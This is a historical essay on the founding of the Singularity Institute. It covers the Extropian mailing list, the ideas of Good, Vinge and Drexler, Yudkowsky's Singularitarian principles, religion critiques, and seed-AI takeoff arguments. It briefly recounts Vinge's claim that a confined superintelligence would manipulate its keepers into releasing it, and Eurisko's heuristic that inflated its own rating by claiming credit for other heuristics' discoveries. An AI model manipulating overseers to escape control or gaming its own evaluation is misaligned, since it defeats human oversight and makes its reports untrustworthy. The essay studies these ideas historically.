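# The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence: Its Founding and Early Mission, 2000 to 2008

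## The Extropian circle and the idea of the Singularity before 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, in Atlanta in July 2000. They wanted to bring about the Singularity, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, as soon as possible by building a machine that could improve its own intelligence. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine would probably destroy humanity unless its builders first solved the problem of its goals. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from the kind of event the institute had set out to hasten. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

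Most of the ideas behind the institute's founding predated 2000. They came from a statistician, a novelist and an engineer, and the founders discussed them on an internet mailing list whose members took all three seriously.

### Good, Vinge and Drexler

The oldest of these ideas is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would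 build one in the twentieth century. His argument also assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next gain easy enough for the process to continue, a premise he did not defend in that passage.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw several routes to it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might join themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Once such minds drove progress, it would speed up and include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still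 shorter time scale. Vinge called this point a singularity because existing models of the future stop working there. He had already used the word in *True Names and Other Dangers*, an earlier collection of his stories, to describe "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

Vinge was much less comfortable with the prospect than Good, who he thought had understood the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that confining it would fail. A person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would, over some years of the prisoner's time, surely find "helpful advice" to give them that also happened to open the door. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted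 rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome. He believed that nobody could prevent the Singularity, because each step towards it brought too great an economic and military advantage, but that people might still influence the conditions under which it began. His paper, which did more than any other to spread the word "Singularity", set out these dangers seven years before the institute opened.

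Molecular nanotechnology, the third idea, is the proposal that molecule-sized machines could build things by placing individual atoms according to a design. The engineer Eric Drexler made it widely known with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and chaired the Foresight Institute, which promoted the field. If some of the machines could also copy themselves, manufacturing would become extremely cheap and fast. In 1999, a newsletter of the Molecular Manufacturing Shortcut Group, part of the National Space Society, ran a notice for Foresight's seventh conference on the subject that described the prospect of products built with atomic precision over the next few decades. Self-copying machines are also a hazard, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, listed "grey goo", a runaway mass of them that consumes the planet, as something that could prevent the Singularity.

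### The Extropians

These ideas came together on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement within transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The Extropians, whose best-known thinker was the philosopher Max More, combined this view with a strong dislike of government. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, found people in Los Angeles who expected to live for ever and travel through space, and who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the institute's director of research in 2007, described the Extropians in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as a group centred in California that wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Yudkowsky shared their enthusiasm for technology and their dislike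 of government for a time. His e-mail signature in June 1999 included the phrases "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".

The list attracted several people who later became well known. A LessWrong post, *A double feature on the Extropians*, names among the prominent members Yudkowsky, Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, each of whom has been suggested as the unknown inventor of Bitcoin because of their work on digital money. The post was written in retrospect and may make the circle look grander than it seemed to its members. Postings from the time confirm part of its account, as Finney, Hanson and Bostrom all took part in a long debate on Vinge's Singularity in September 1998. Much of the earlier record is gone. In June 1999 a fellow member told Yudkowsky that the list had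 once been open only to paying members and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was appalled and compared the loss to the burning of a library.

The list also brought the founders together. Sabine Atkins (2000), in *Introducing another Atkins*, wrote that she had subscribed from Germany at the end of 1998, under her maiden name Stoeckel, and had met her husband Brian there. The evidence that Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met through the list is indirect. Both men posted to it, and an exchange in Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, shows that by June 1999 Yudkowsky's long page on AI design was on the same domain that the Atkinses used for their e-mail. So they were probably cooperating at least a year before the founding. In March 2000 Brian Atkins (2000), in *To D. Brin*, forwarded a proposal for Extropian philanthropy to the list and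 commented that an organisation which helped to get projects funded would be a good thing.

### Yudkowsky before the institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in Chicago on 11 September 1979, left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems. He taught himself and did not attend high school or college. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he named Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which he read at nine, as one of his main childhood influences. Pournelle was responding to writers who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources, and Yudkowsky came away with a clear idea of which side was good and which was bad in arguments about technology.

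Yudkowsky (1998) gave an account of his conversion to the Singularity much closer to the event. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he told the Extropians that he had grown up wanting to upload his mind into a computer, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library and reached the sentence about the singularity on page 47. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He dated this to a few months before he published his first essay on the subject, which puts it in 1996, when he was 16 or had just turned 17.

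Yudkowsky (1996) announced that essay, "Staring into the Singularity", on 18 November 1996 in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. He described it as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. It contained what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Vinge had argued that the Singularity was unavoidable and dangerous. Yudkowsky, then 17, kept the idea that it was unavoidable but replaced the warning with a duty to reach it quickly.

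The essay's best-known argument starts from the assumption that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that at some point machines as capable as people take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would grow without limit within that time. Nothing physical grows without limit, and the sum doesn't show where the doublings would stop. It does show how an ordinary trend could become very abrupt once the machines doing the research were themselves getting faster.

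Surviving copies of the essay are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 1996. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one Yudkowsky had updated in 2000, by which time it linked to the institute's website. The announcement is better evidence, as is a message of 3 December 1996, *Re: Singularity-worship*, in which he copied out the essay's opening definition of smartness as the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. By 1998 he thought he had got large parts of the essay wrong.

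Yudkowsky's second large work, "Coding a Transhuman AI", was about how to build the machine. He released a temporary version on 7 September 1998, in the middle of the debate on Vinge (Yudkowsky, 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*). It was about half finished at 210 kilobytes, and one of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". "Power" is a word from Vinge's fiction for a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task. The work describes a seed AI, which starts below human level but can redesign itself.

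Max More objected to the premise that Good had left undefended. He accepted that someone would eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence, but doubted that drastically superhuman intelligence would follow at once. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and conceded that there was some evidence for it. All humans operate at about the same level of intelligence, which might mean that minds in general tend to get stuck there. He replied that human brains do not rewire themselves by deliberate design, so their common level is weak evidence about a system that can rewrite its own program. He argued that a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and could perceive program code as directly as people perceive shapes, so its programming ability would already be far beyond the human level. He expected any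 serious obstacle to come earlier, before the machine understood its own architecture, though he wrote more than once in the document that More could be right. Yudkowsky's reply is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about software that nobody had written, and neither man had experimental evidence.

By 1999 Yudkowsky was looking for people and money. In *NOW: What needs doing*, he asked for someone to approach the major "Silicon Tycoons" for funding, and for a website that could recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted a restricted mailing list for people working to bring about the Singularity, and soon set one up himself. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that members of the Extropians list had complained of too little practical discussion, too few people with resources and too many poor posts. The new list would admit people with time,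 brains, influence or money, and he was prepared to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because brains were in good supply.

The launch date usually given for this list, 11 March 1999, is almost certainly a month too early. It comes from the list's charter, which has "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March was a Thursday that year. The message containing the charter went out on 5 April and gave the launch date as 11 April, a Sunday. On 9 April, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, still referred to the launch as upcoming.

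The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, along with the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action, or recommend one as worth popularising, but had to go back to the Extropians to argue further. The people most intent on causing a Singularity therefore had a meeting place where discussing whether they should was off topic. The rule was meant to keep a working list practical, and Yudkowsky called such questions entirely legitimate.

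According to Timelines, members of the list first heard about a strategy document with the working title "Creating the Singularity" in September 1999. Yudkowsky published it on 1 January 2000 as *The Plan to Singularity* ("the Plan" for short). It proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. On the same day he published "The Singularitarian Principles", which set out the movement's creed.

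### Future shock levels

Yudkowsky also gave this circle a scale for sorting its audience by the most extreme technology they could contemplate calmly. Its "future shock levels" are named after Alvin Toffler's book *Future Shock*. People at level 0 are comfortable with everyday technology. Level 1 covers the near frontier, such as virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level 2 adds medical immortality and interplanetary travel. People at level 3 can accept nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI and mind uploading. Level 4 is the Singularity itself, with superintelligence and the end of life in any familiar form.

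People could use the scale to judge how much to tell a newcomer. The Foresight Institute's notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, which calls Yudkowsky one of the institute's Senior Associates, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". As a test, it suggested that lower levels should seem boring and higher ones "flaky". The notice recommended the scale as a tool for spreading ideas and pointed out that careful wording could move people up it. Many readers instead used the scale to say which technologies fascinated them. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky objected in 2000 that it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked a person, though he conceded that he should probably revise the document to fit how people used it.

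The SL4 mailing list took its name from the top of the scale, "Shock Level Four", and was for people already comfortable enough with the idea of superintelligent AI to discuss it. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, five weeks after Yudkowsky published the Plan and less than six months before the institute's founding.

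## Singularitarianism, the institute's founding creed

By the time the SL4 list opened, the people who wanted to bring about the Singularity called themselves Singularitarians. Yudkowsky (2000) had already defined a Singularitarian in *The Singularitarian Principles* as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who "works to that end".

The surviving text of the Principles is an extended edition of the one Yudkowsky published on 1 January 2000. He revised it on 19 April 2001, nine months after the institute's founding, and it mentions Friendly AI, an AI designed so that its goals are benevolent and stay so as it improves itself. Some older sentences remain, so Yudkowsky looks forward to the creation of the Singularity Institute in one place and lists it among existing institutions in another. He had seen the need for changes in October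 2000, when he recommended the Principles to another Extropian, looked through them again and added the revision to his to-do list.

### The word "Singularitarian"

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The date comes from later reference works. More (2001) left the word out of the glossary of Extropian terms he posted that December, but named it as one of the obvious entries he had not yet tried to add. He did credit Plus with coining "evoluture" (an organism produced by evolution) in June 1991, so Plus was at least inventing words that year.

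Plus's word "Singularitarian" described people who held an opinion, and Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who acted on it. In the Principles he changed an older definition, which covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, in two ways. The ending "-arian" would now mean an active advocate, and "Singularity" would mean the future event instead of the idea. A person who was certain that the Singularity was coming but did nothing about it would no longer qualify. Yudkowsky was already using the word this way in April 1999, although the redefinition is usually dated to 2000. His mailing-list charter from that month described Singularitarians as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible".

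The science fiction writer Damien Broderick said in December 2001 that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had "appropriated" the term. Yudkowsky replied that Plus had given permission, and that the word now meant "Singularity activist" rather than "Singularity expecter". In a later account quoted on the Alignment Forum, he said he had asked Plus for ownership of the word when he decided to build a movement.

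The narrower meaning did not last. The inventor Ray Kurzweil titled a chapter of his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and applied the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has "reflected on its implications for his or her own life", a standard that required no action. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singularitarianism* (steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, 2013) noted that some people used the word for anyone who predicts a singularity, which is close to Plus's original meaning. It also recorded Yudkowsky's suggestion, perhaps a joke, that the original activists should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The institute eventually gave up the word "Singularity" as well. Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil had cofounded in 2008, bought the institute's conference and the "Singularity" brand, according to the LessWrong post *The Singularity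 Wars*, and the institute chose its present name.

### The definitional principles

Singularitarianism has nine principles. In an early draft, Yudkowsky tried to make each one an absolute test that would apply even to an AI that shared the goal, but he had to add so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. Four held up well enough for him to treat them as part of the definition. He called the other five descriptive, meaning that most Singularitarians would accept them but nobody had to.

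The principle of Singularity allows wide disagreement about the future. One person may expect very fast economic growth that ends poverty, another may expect every human to move into a private paradise inside a computer, and a third may think prediction is pointless. Yudkowsky thought all three should divide their efforts in roughly the same way. He included the principle because he believed the idea changed the people who held it. Someone who tries to imagine a mind more rational than any human begins to notice which of their own habits are merely human, and can then try to remove or counteract them.

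Activism requires a will to act, which Yudkowsky treated as a matter of degree. He gave a score of 25 per cent to helping when a chance came along, 50 per cent to looking for chances, and 80 per cent to full-scale planning that created new ones. He admitted that for the time being many people's activism might consist of waiting for something to do, but he hoped the institute would change this.

Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event with a technological cause. Yudkowsky's test was whether people would bring it about by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. Greater intelligence therefore had to come from better hardware, such as an AI or an altered brain, and a new personal philosophy would not count. He also held that the Singularity was a possible outcome that people had to cause, not destiny, and he wanted anyone who thought it morally fated to keep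 quiet about it. This was a precaution, because he expected publicity to attract "a lot of loonies" who would distort the word or take it over. But Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, an undated introduction to the movement that already recommends Friendly AI, says that Singularitarians regard the Singularity as inevitable.

Under the principle of globalism, a Singularitarian must share whatever fate he or she expects for most of humanity. Yudkowsky compared the word "Singularitarian" with "libertarian". Someone who wants liberty only for himself might as well support a dictatorship that he heads, and nobody would call him a libertarian. Singularitarians don't have to be altruistic, and can be "in it for the godhood" so long as godhood is available to everyone else. Yudkowsky warned that if people who wanted a Singularity for a chosen few took over the movement, outsiders would call its members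 Nazis and be right.

### Hard cases

Yudkowsky tested these principles on difficult cases, which show that the one-sentence definition is too broad without them. Suppose a woman wants to be the first person to upload her mind into a computer, and believes that the first upload will take everything and exclude the rest of humanity. She fits the short definition because she thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and is working to do so, but the principle of globalism rules her out. Yudkowsky called her a "posthumanist", someone who wants an event that would count as a Singularity but wants it for herself.

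Yudkowsky also excluded researchers who would count another team's success as a failure. A Singularitarian could believe that the first group to develop AI would control the universe, but had to be willing to let a fellow Singularitarian get there first. Yudkowsky could ask for this because he thought the forces involved would be far too large for ideological differences between individual humans to "raise a blip". That reasoning holds only if the outcome depends little on who builds the machine. If the builders' choices determine its goals, a careful researcher has a strong reason to care who wins. The revised text contains both ideas, since Yudkowsky went on to say that a Friendly AI might respect every individual's choices, but he did not say there what this implied for rival teams.

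A Singularitarian may believe that the Singularity is the Apocalypse of a particular religion, provided that he describes a natural event that will trigger a religious one and keeps his faith out of the engineering. If his real goal is Armageddon, he should call himself an "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky advised believers to mention a religious purpose at most once, mainly to prevent religious quarrels. He added that he would immediately perform a magical ritual for creating an AI if he were convinced he had found one, though history gave him no reason to think that one would work.

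### Utopia, survival and intelligence

Apotheosis, one of three descriptive principles that give reasons for wanting a Singularity, is the hope of endless growth in mind and character for every human being. Yudkowsky contrasted it with the 150,000 deaths that occur every day and with evils ranging from child abuse to tyranny, all of which he said he was working to stop permanently. He wrote that the hope could "never be a promise", because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people. He included the principle because it gave altruists and selfish transhumanists a common goal.

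The argument for speed came from the principle of Solidarity. Yudkowsky reasoned that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He thought the leading danger was nanowar, war fought with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology. A superintelligence could at least have a conscience, so he concluded that humanity's best chance of survival was to create one as fast as possible. He argued that delay would let living people die of old age, and that enforcing it would push the research into secrecy, probably in the hands of rogue states or terrorists. He said that even a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal that everyone could share. He also admitted that his argument did not explain why the sky shows no sign of other civilisations, and that he could not think of any outcome for an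 intelligent species, good or bad, that would.

Yudkowsky gave the principle of Intelligence as his ultimate reason for being a Singularitarian. He reasoned that a Neanderthal could not have followed his argument, and that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He inferred that at least one equally deep argument was still unknown to him, and that minds better able to find such arguments ought to exist. This inference supports humility more than haste, because people who may be badly wrong about what matters have reason to want better judgement, but also to be careful with an act they cannot undo. Yudkowsky did see the principle as a protection against fanaticism. He accepted that he might be a fanatic but refused to be a stupid one, and promised that "That's stupid" would always outrank ideology.

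### What the creed implied for an organisation

The principle of independence, which Yudkowsky considered the most personal and most controversial, concerned how Singularitarians should work together. Each was to treat the Singularity as a personal goal, and the last one would carry on if all the others died in an accident. He wrote that an organisation of a thousand people was only a useful delusion in a thousand minds, and that he, Vinge and the institute had only as much authority over other Singularitarians as those people chose to grant.

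Yudkowsky illustrated this with three people. Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. In Yudkowsky's view, Alice is using Bob to reach her own goal, and Carol is using Bob so that she can spend more time writing AIs. He rejected the usual view that Alice is a patron, that Bob owes her gratitude and that Carol owes Bob obedience. He called the arrangement egalitarian and conceded that he did not yet know how well it would work. It works as long as all three want the same thing in the same form, but the principle contains no procedure for settling a disagreement between Alice and Carol about how to build the AI.

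In the April 1999 charter of his mailing list, Yudkowsky disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians and said that controlling the membership gave him only "the job of guessing" who was one. But he also said he would scrutinise every candidate very closely, ask for a summary of their first post and remove people who could not spell, reason or keep to the topic. Members could hold a non-binding poll to find out whether an opinion had at least 80 per cent support before anyone attributed it to Singularitarians in general. Every poll had to include the option of saying that the subject was unsuitable for a consensus.

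Worley took the same position on loyalty in his FAQ. He wrote that the movement's elite consisted of ideas, and he declined to name any famous members. He answered the question of why anyone should trust Singularitarians by saying that people should read the ideas and judge whether they were valid.

The last principle, Nonsuppression, forbade Singularitarians from initiating the suppression of any technology, even nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to lead to a short, planetwide war. Part of his case was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by attacking but both do worse if both attack. He argued that for every futurist who loves one technology and fears a second, there is probably another who feels the reverse, and if they sabotage each other, the decisions pass to people who have thought less about the future. He also compared regulation to a match dropped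 in a fireworks factory, because a legislator who learned enough to regulate nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well.

As an exception, Singularitarians could oppose a project that deliberately moved against them. Yudkowsky also favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technologies, as with nuclear weapons, but not stopping their development. The rule made no exception for an AI project that was well-meaning but dangerous. Worley took the same attitude towards the public, asking readers who were frightened by the Singularity to "show restraint", to refrain from blocking it, and to work on safe versions of the technology instead.

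### The charge of religion

People close to the movement joked about cults before outsiders seriously accused it of being one. In November 1996, while Extropians were discussing how to present their ideas to the public, Yudkowsky wrote that they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". In September 2000, when some members wanted to vote on changing the name to "Singularians", John Grigg proposed "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap, denied that the group was a cult and referred him to the principle of Independence. A few minutes later, he added that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them happened to be right.

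He had private reasons to be sensitive about this. On 23 July 2000, the month the institute was founded, Yudkowsky (2000), in *RELI*, told the Extropians that he had just informed his Orthodox Jewish family that he did not share their faith. His disagreements had begun when he was five. Until a month earlier, he had posted nothing between Friday night and Saturday night, because Jewish law forbade him to use a computer on the Sabbath. Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel were among the six people who had kept his secret. Given this history, he probably did not found a religion on purpose, though he may still have built a substitute for one.

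Later critics saw Singularitarianism as a religious belief. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision", and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was the rapture for nerds. (In the Christian doctrine of the rapture, Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind.) Horgan considered it escapism and wanted engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of the debate, lists the academics Proudfoot and Bringsjord among those who viewed the Singularity as a religious idea. James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, placed it in the history of millennialism, the expectation that a sudden transformation will end the present order and begin a perfect one. He worried that some people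 might turn to violence, because people on several sides now believed that the fate of humanity was at stake.

Yudkowsky had already answered much of this in the Principles. He denied that they were articles of faith, and people could reject most of them and still call themselves Singularitarians. He also wrote that the Singularity had to have physical causes, that no one held authority, and that a good outcome was uncertain. Globalism is the clearest difference from the rapture, since believers could expect only what unbelievers would also receive. Earlier versions of the Alignment Forum entry on the movement contain much the same defence.

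The same document also contains evidence for the critics' view. It opens with a scene set "a few years before the end". It promises readers relief from guilt if they try to save the world, and the name of its central hope, Apotheosis, means becoming a god. Reciting principles was also familiar in these circles. In October 2000, Yudkowsky recommended his own principles to an Extropian who had just praised an old version of the Extropian Principles as easy "to remember and to chant". On this evidence, "religion" is a poor description if the word implies the supernatural, obedience or a reward reserved for the faithful. "Millenarian" fits better, because the founders expected a total transformation of life within a few decades, though they thought that it might not happen and that it might kill them.

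Since 2023 the argument has been about a larger group of movements. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an online summary of their 2024 paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the ambition to build human-level AI largely to values that Gebru and Torres connect with eugenics. Torres has also called the bundle "a new, secular religion" whose followers hope to make heaven in this world.

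Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answered that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world at least since the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if a community working for a better world counts as a religion, there is nothing sinister about religion. Brennan also objected that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven views as if they held them all. That objection is stronger for the present than for 2000. Yudkowsky wrote in the Principles that Singularitarianism's intellectual heritage came from transhumanism and Extropianism, so the first three views in the acronym do belong together for the institute's founders. Effective altruism and longtermism did not yet exist as movements in 2000.

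The science writer Adam Becker explains the appeal differently. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes the Singularity as the promise that a powerful enough computer and clever enough code will solve every problem of politics and economics, which he calls "Utopia, algorithmically guaranteed." His main target is Kurzweil, whose forecasts rest on exponential trends. Becker replies that such trends always end, and that computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because engineers increased their research effort eighteen-fold. The promise to solve every problem fits the Principles very well, since Yudkowsky said he was on track to solve "quite literally, all the problems of the world". Sarosiek (2025) also criticized Kurzweil for treating the Singularity as inevitable, calling his vision of 2024 a "secular eschatology".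 That criticism does not fit the Principles, and neither does Becker's word "guaranteed", because Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on what people did and asked for activists for that reason.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of predictions about AI, is less polemical. It claims that the movement went out of fashion but deeply influenced how many technical experts and futurists now think about human-level AI. If so, the quality of the movement's arguments matters more than their resemblance to theology. A LessWrong post, *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, conceded that some enthusiasts behave in a very religious way, but argued that the definition of a word as vague as "religion" was hardly worth disputing and that the real question was whether the singularity hypothesis was plausible and what would follow from it. For the founders, its plausibility depended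 on whether anyone could build an AI able to redesign itself.

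## Seed AI, the machine the institute meant to build

In the Plan, Yudkowsky proposed building a seed AI, a kind of program he had been describing since 1998. It would use each gain in intelligence to improve its own design until it passed the human level. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* gives a shorter definition: an AI that can "understand and rewrite its own source code". Understanding is the hard part, since some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection without becoming more intelligent. A seed AI would have to know what each part of its program was for in order to replace that part with something better.

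An ordinary learning program does not meet this definition. A spam filter gets better at recognising junk mail as it sees more of it, but it cannot improve the learning procedure its programmers chose. A human-level AI need not be a seed AI either. Yudkowsky thought it would be considerably easier to build a system with parts that it could neither understand nor modify. Such a machine might be as clever as its makers and even help them design a successor, but it would stay at the same level until somebody else improved it.

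Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to cause an intelligence explosion, but a seed AI could instead improve itself a little and then stop. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines such a system partly by its ability to improve itself without human intervention, and says that success would depend on "adequate starting conditions". The founders therefore needed a reason to think that self-improvement would continue once it started.

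### The argument for takeoff

Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *Singularity Analysis*, his 1998 reply to Max More, which relates power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence is the result, and includes skill at programming.

In the short term power is fixed, or at least capped, so the first gains have to come from efficiency. The AI makes its own code more efficient. On the same hardware, the improved program is more intelligent and therefore a better programmer, so it finds improvements it would have missed before. These raise its intelligence again. Eventually it can design better circuits or help with nanotechnology, and from then on its power grows as well.

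Whether this loop runs away depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If the first redesign adds 10 units of intelligence and each later gain is half the previous one, the gains add up to 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 + …) and progress fades out. More generally, if each gain is *r* times the previous one, the total is 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. The real ratio would change as the program changed, so an AI might slow down at an obstacle, get past it and speed up again.

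Yudkowsky also described this as the slope of efficiency plotted against intelligence. Where the slope is nearly flat, extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, and the AI has "bottlenecked". Where each gain produces another large enough to keep the process going, the AI has reached what he called the Transcend Point. He expected this to happen when the AI understood its own architecture, because it could then write new abilities instead of only speeding up those its programmers had given it.

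Each redesign of a seed AI may yield less than the one before, because the easy improvements come first. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in the Plan, where he imagined a worldwide pool through which AIs would exchange improvements and wondered whether it would produce all its interesting results in the first two days. J. S. Hall later pointed out that if humans can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can also build its equal, but it does not follow that either can go on improving itself without limit. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed work on such software and analysed the limits that computation places on it.

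Yudkowsky thought the speed of takeoff depended partly on hardware. Suppose a clumsy first seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then became as efficient as a brain, its old mind would fit into 1 per cent of the machine, and it could use the other 99 per cent to become more intelligent, so takeoff would be fast. In the opposite case, good programmers would reach human-equivalent ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power. That AI would have no spare hardware and might be unable to improve on its creators' work. It could stay at the human level for years, through two or three further doublings of computing power, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

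Yudkowsky himself expected a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards" that would begin below the human level and pass it quickly. In the Plan he added that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals were, and inferred that programming ability rises steeply around the human level. This is weak evidence, since Neanderthals never had the chance to program. The two hardware cases are more instructive. They give opposite results, and choosing between them depends on how much computing power a first seed AI would need, which nobody could measure in 1998. Yudkowsky subtitled the document "A Series of Educated Guesses".

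Billy Brown, another Extropian, accepted that takeoff might happen and saw it as a reason to build something else. In 1998 he asked why anyone should attempt a sentient, self-enhancing entity, which he considered extremely dangerous. He proposed using much of Yudkowsky's design for a non-sentient AI, a powerful tool that people could use to solve problems, including how to write better AIs. He thought it would improve more slowly, but that its makers could finish it much sooner and use it to enhance human beings before any AI was in a position to take over.

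### Eurisko

In the Plan, Yudkowsky ranked Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, above every other program, both as a seed AI and as AI in general. Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. Eurisko also explored the heuristics themselves. It could examine a rule, change it, try the new version and keep it if it worked, and it could do the same with the rules for changing rules.

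Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament based on the science fiction game Traveller, where each player designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget. Its fleet of many slow, heavily armed ships won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design. The program also found new designs for microchip components. Lenat regularly looked through its results and removed the useless ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament victory and Eurisko 40. One heuristic the program produced earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries.

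Eurisko worked in several unrelated fields and improved some of its own methods, both of which Yudkowsky wanted. But as he acknowledged in 1998, it could not program itself to deal with a new domain, so Lenat had to supply a model of each subject. Yudkowsky took this as a historical precedent for the architectural bottleneck. Eurisko was the best evidence that a program could improve itself, but it was therefore also evidence that such improvement runs out.

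Outsiders had trouble judging how much Eurisko had achieved, because Lenat did not publish its source code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) conceded that the results of AM and Eurisko were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated". He still thought them unprecedented, and was surprised that hardly anyone had reused the idea of heuristics that modify themselves. Even Lenat seemed not to have used it in his next project, Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky guessed that other researchers found the system too complex to rebuild without the code. Lenat, who knew the program best, may also have concluded that it would not go much further.

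### Aicore and the self-optimizing compiler

The Plan's first aim in AI was to match Eurisko with code that anyone could use and then exceed it. Yudkowsky worked backwards from the finished mind to technologies that programmers could begin on in 2000. He wrote in his notes that he saw a complete path before dawn on 28 April 1999.

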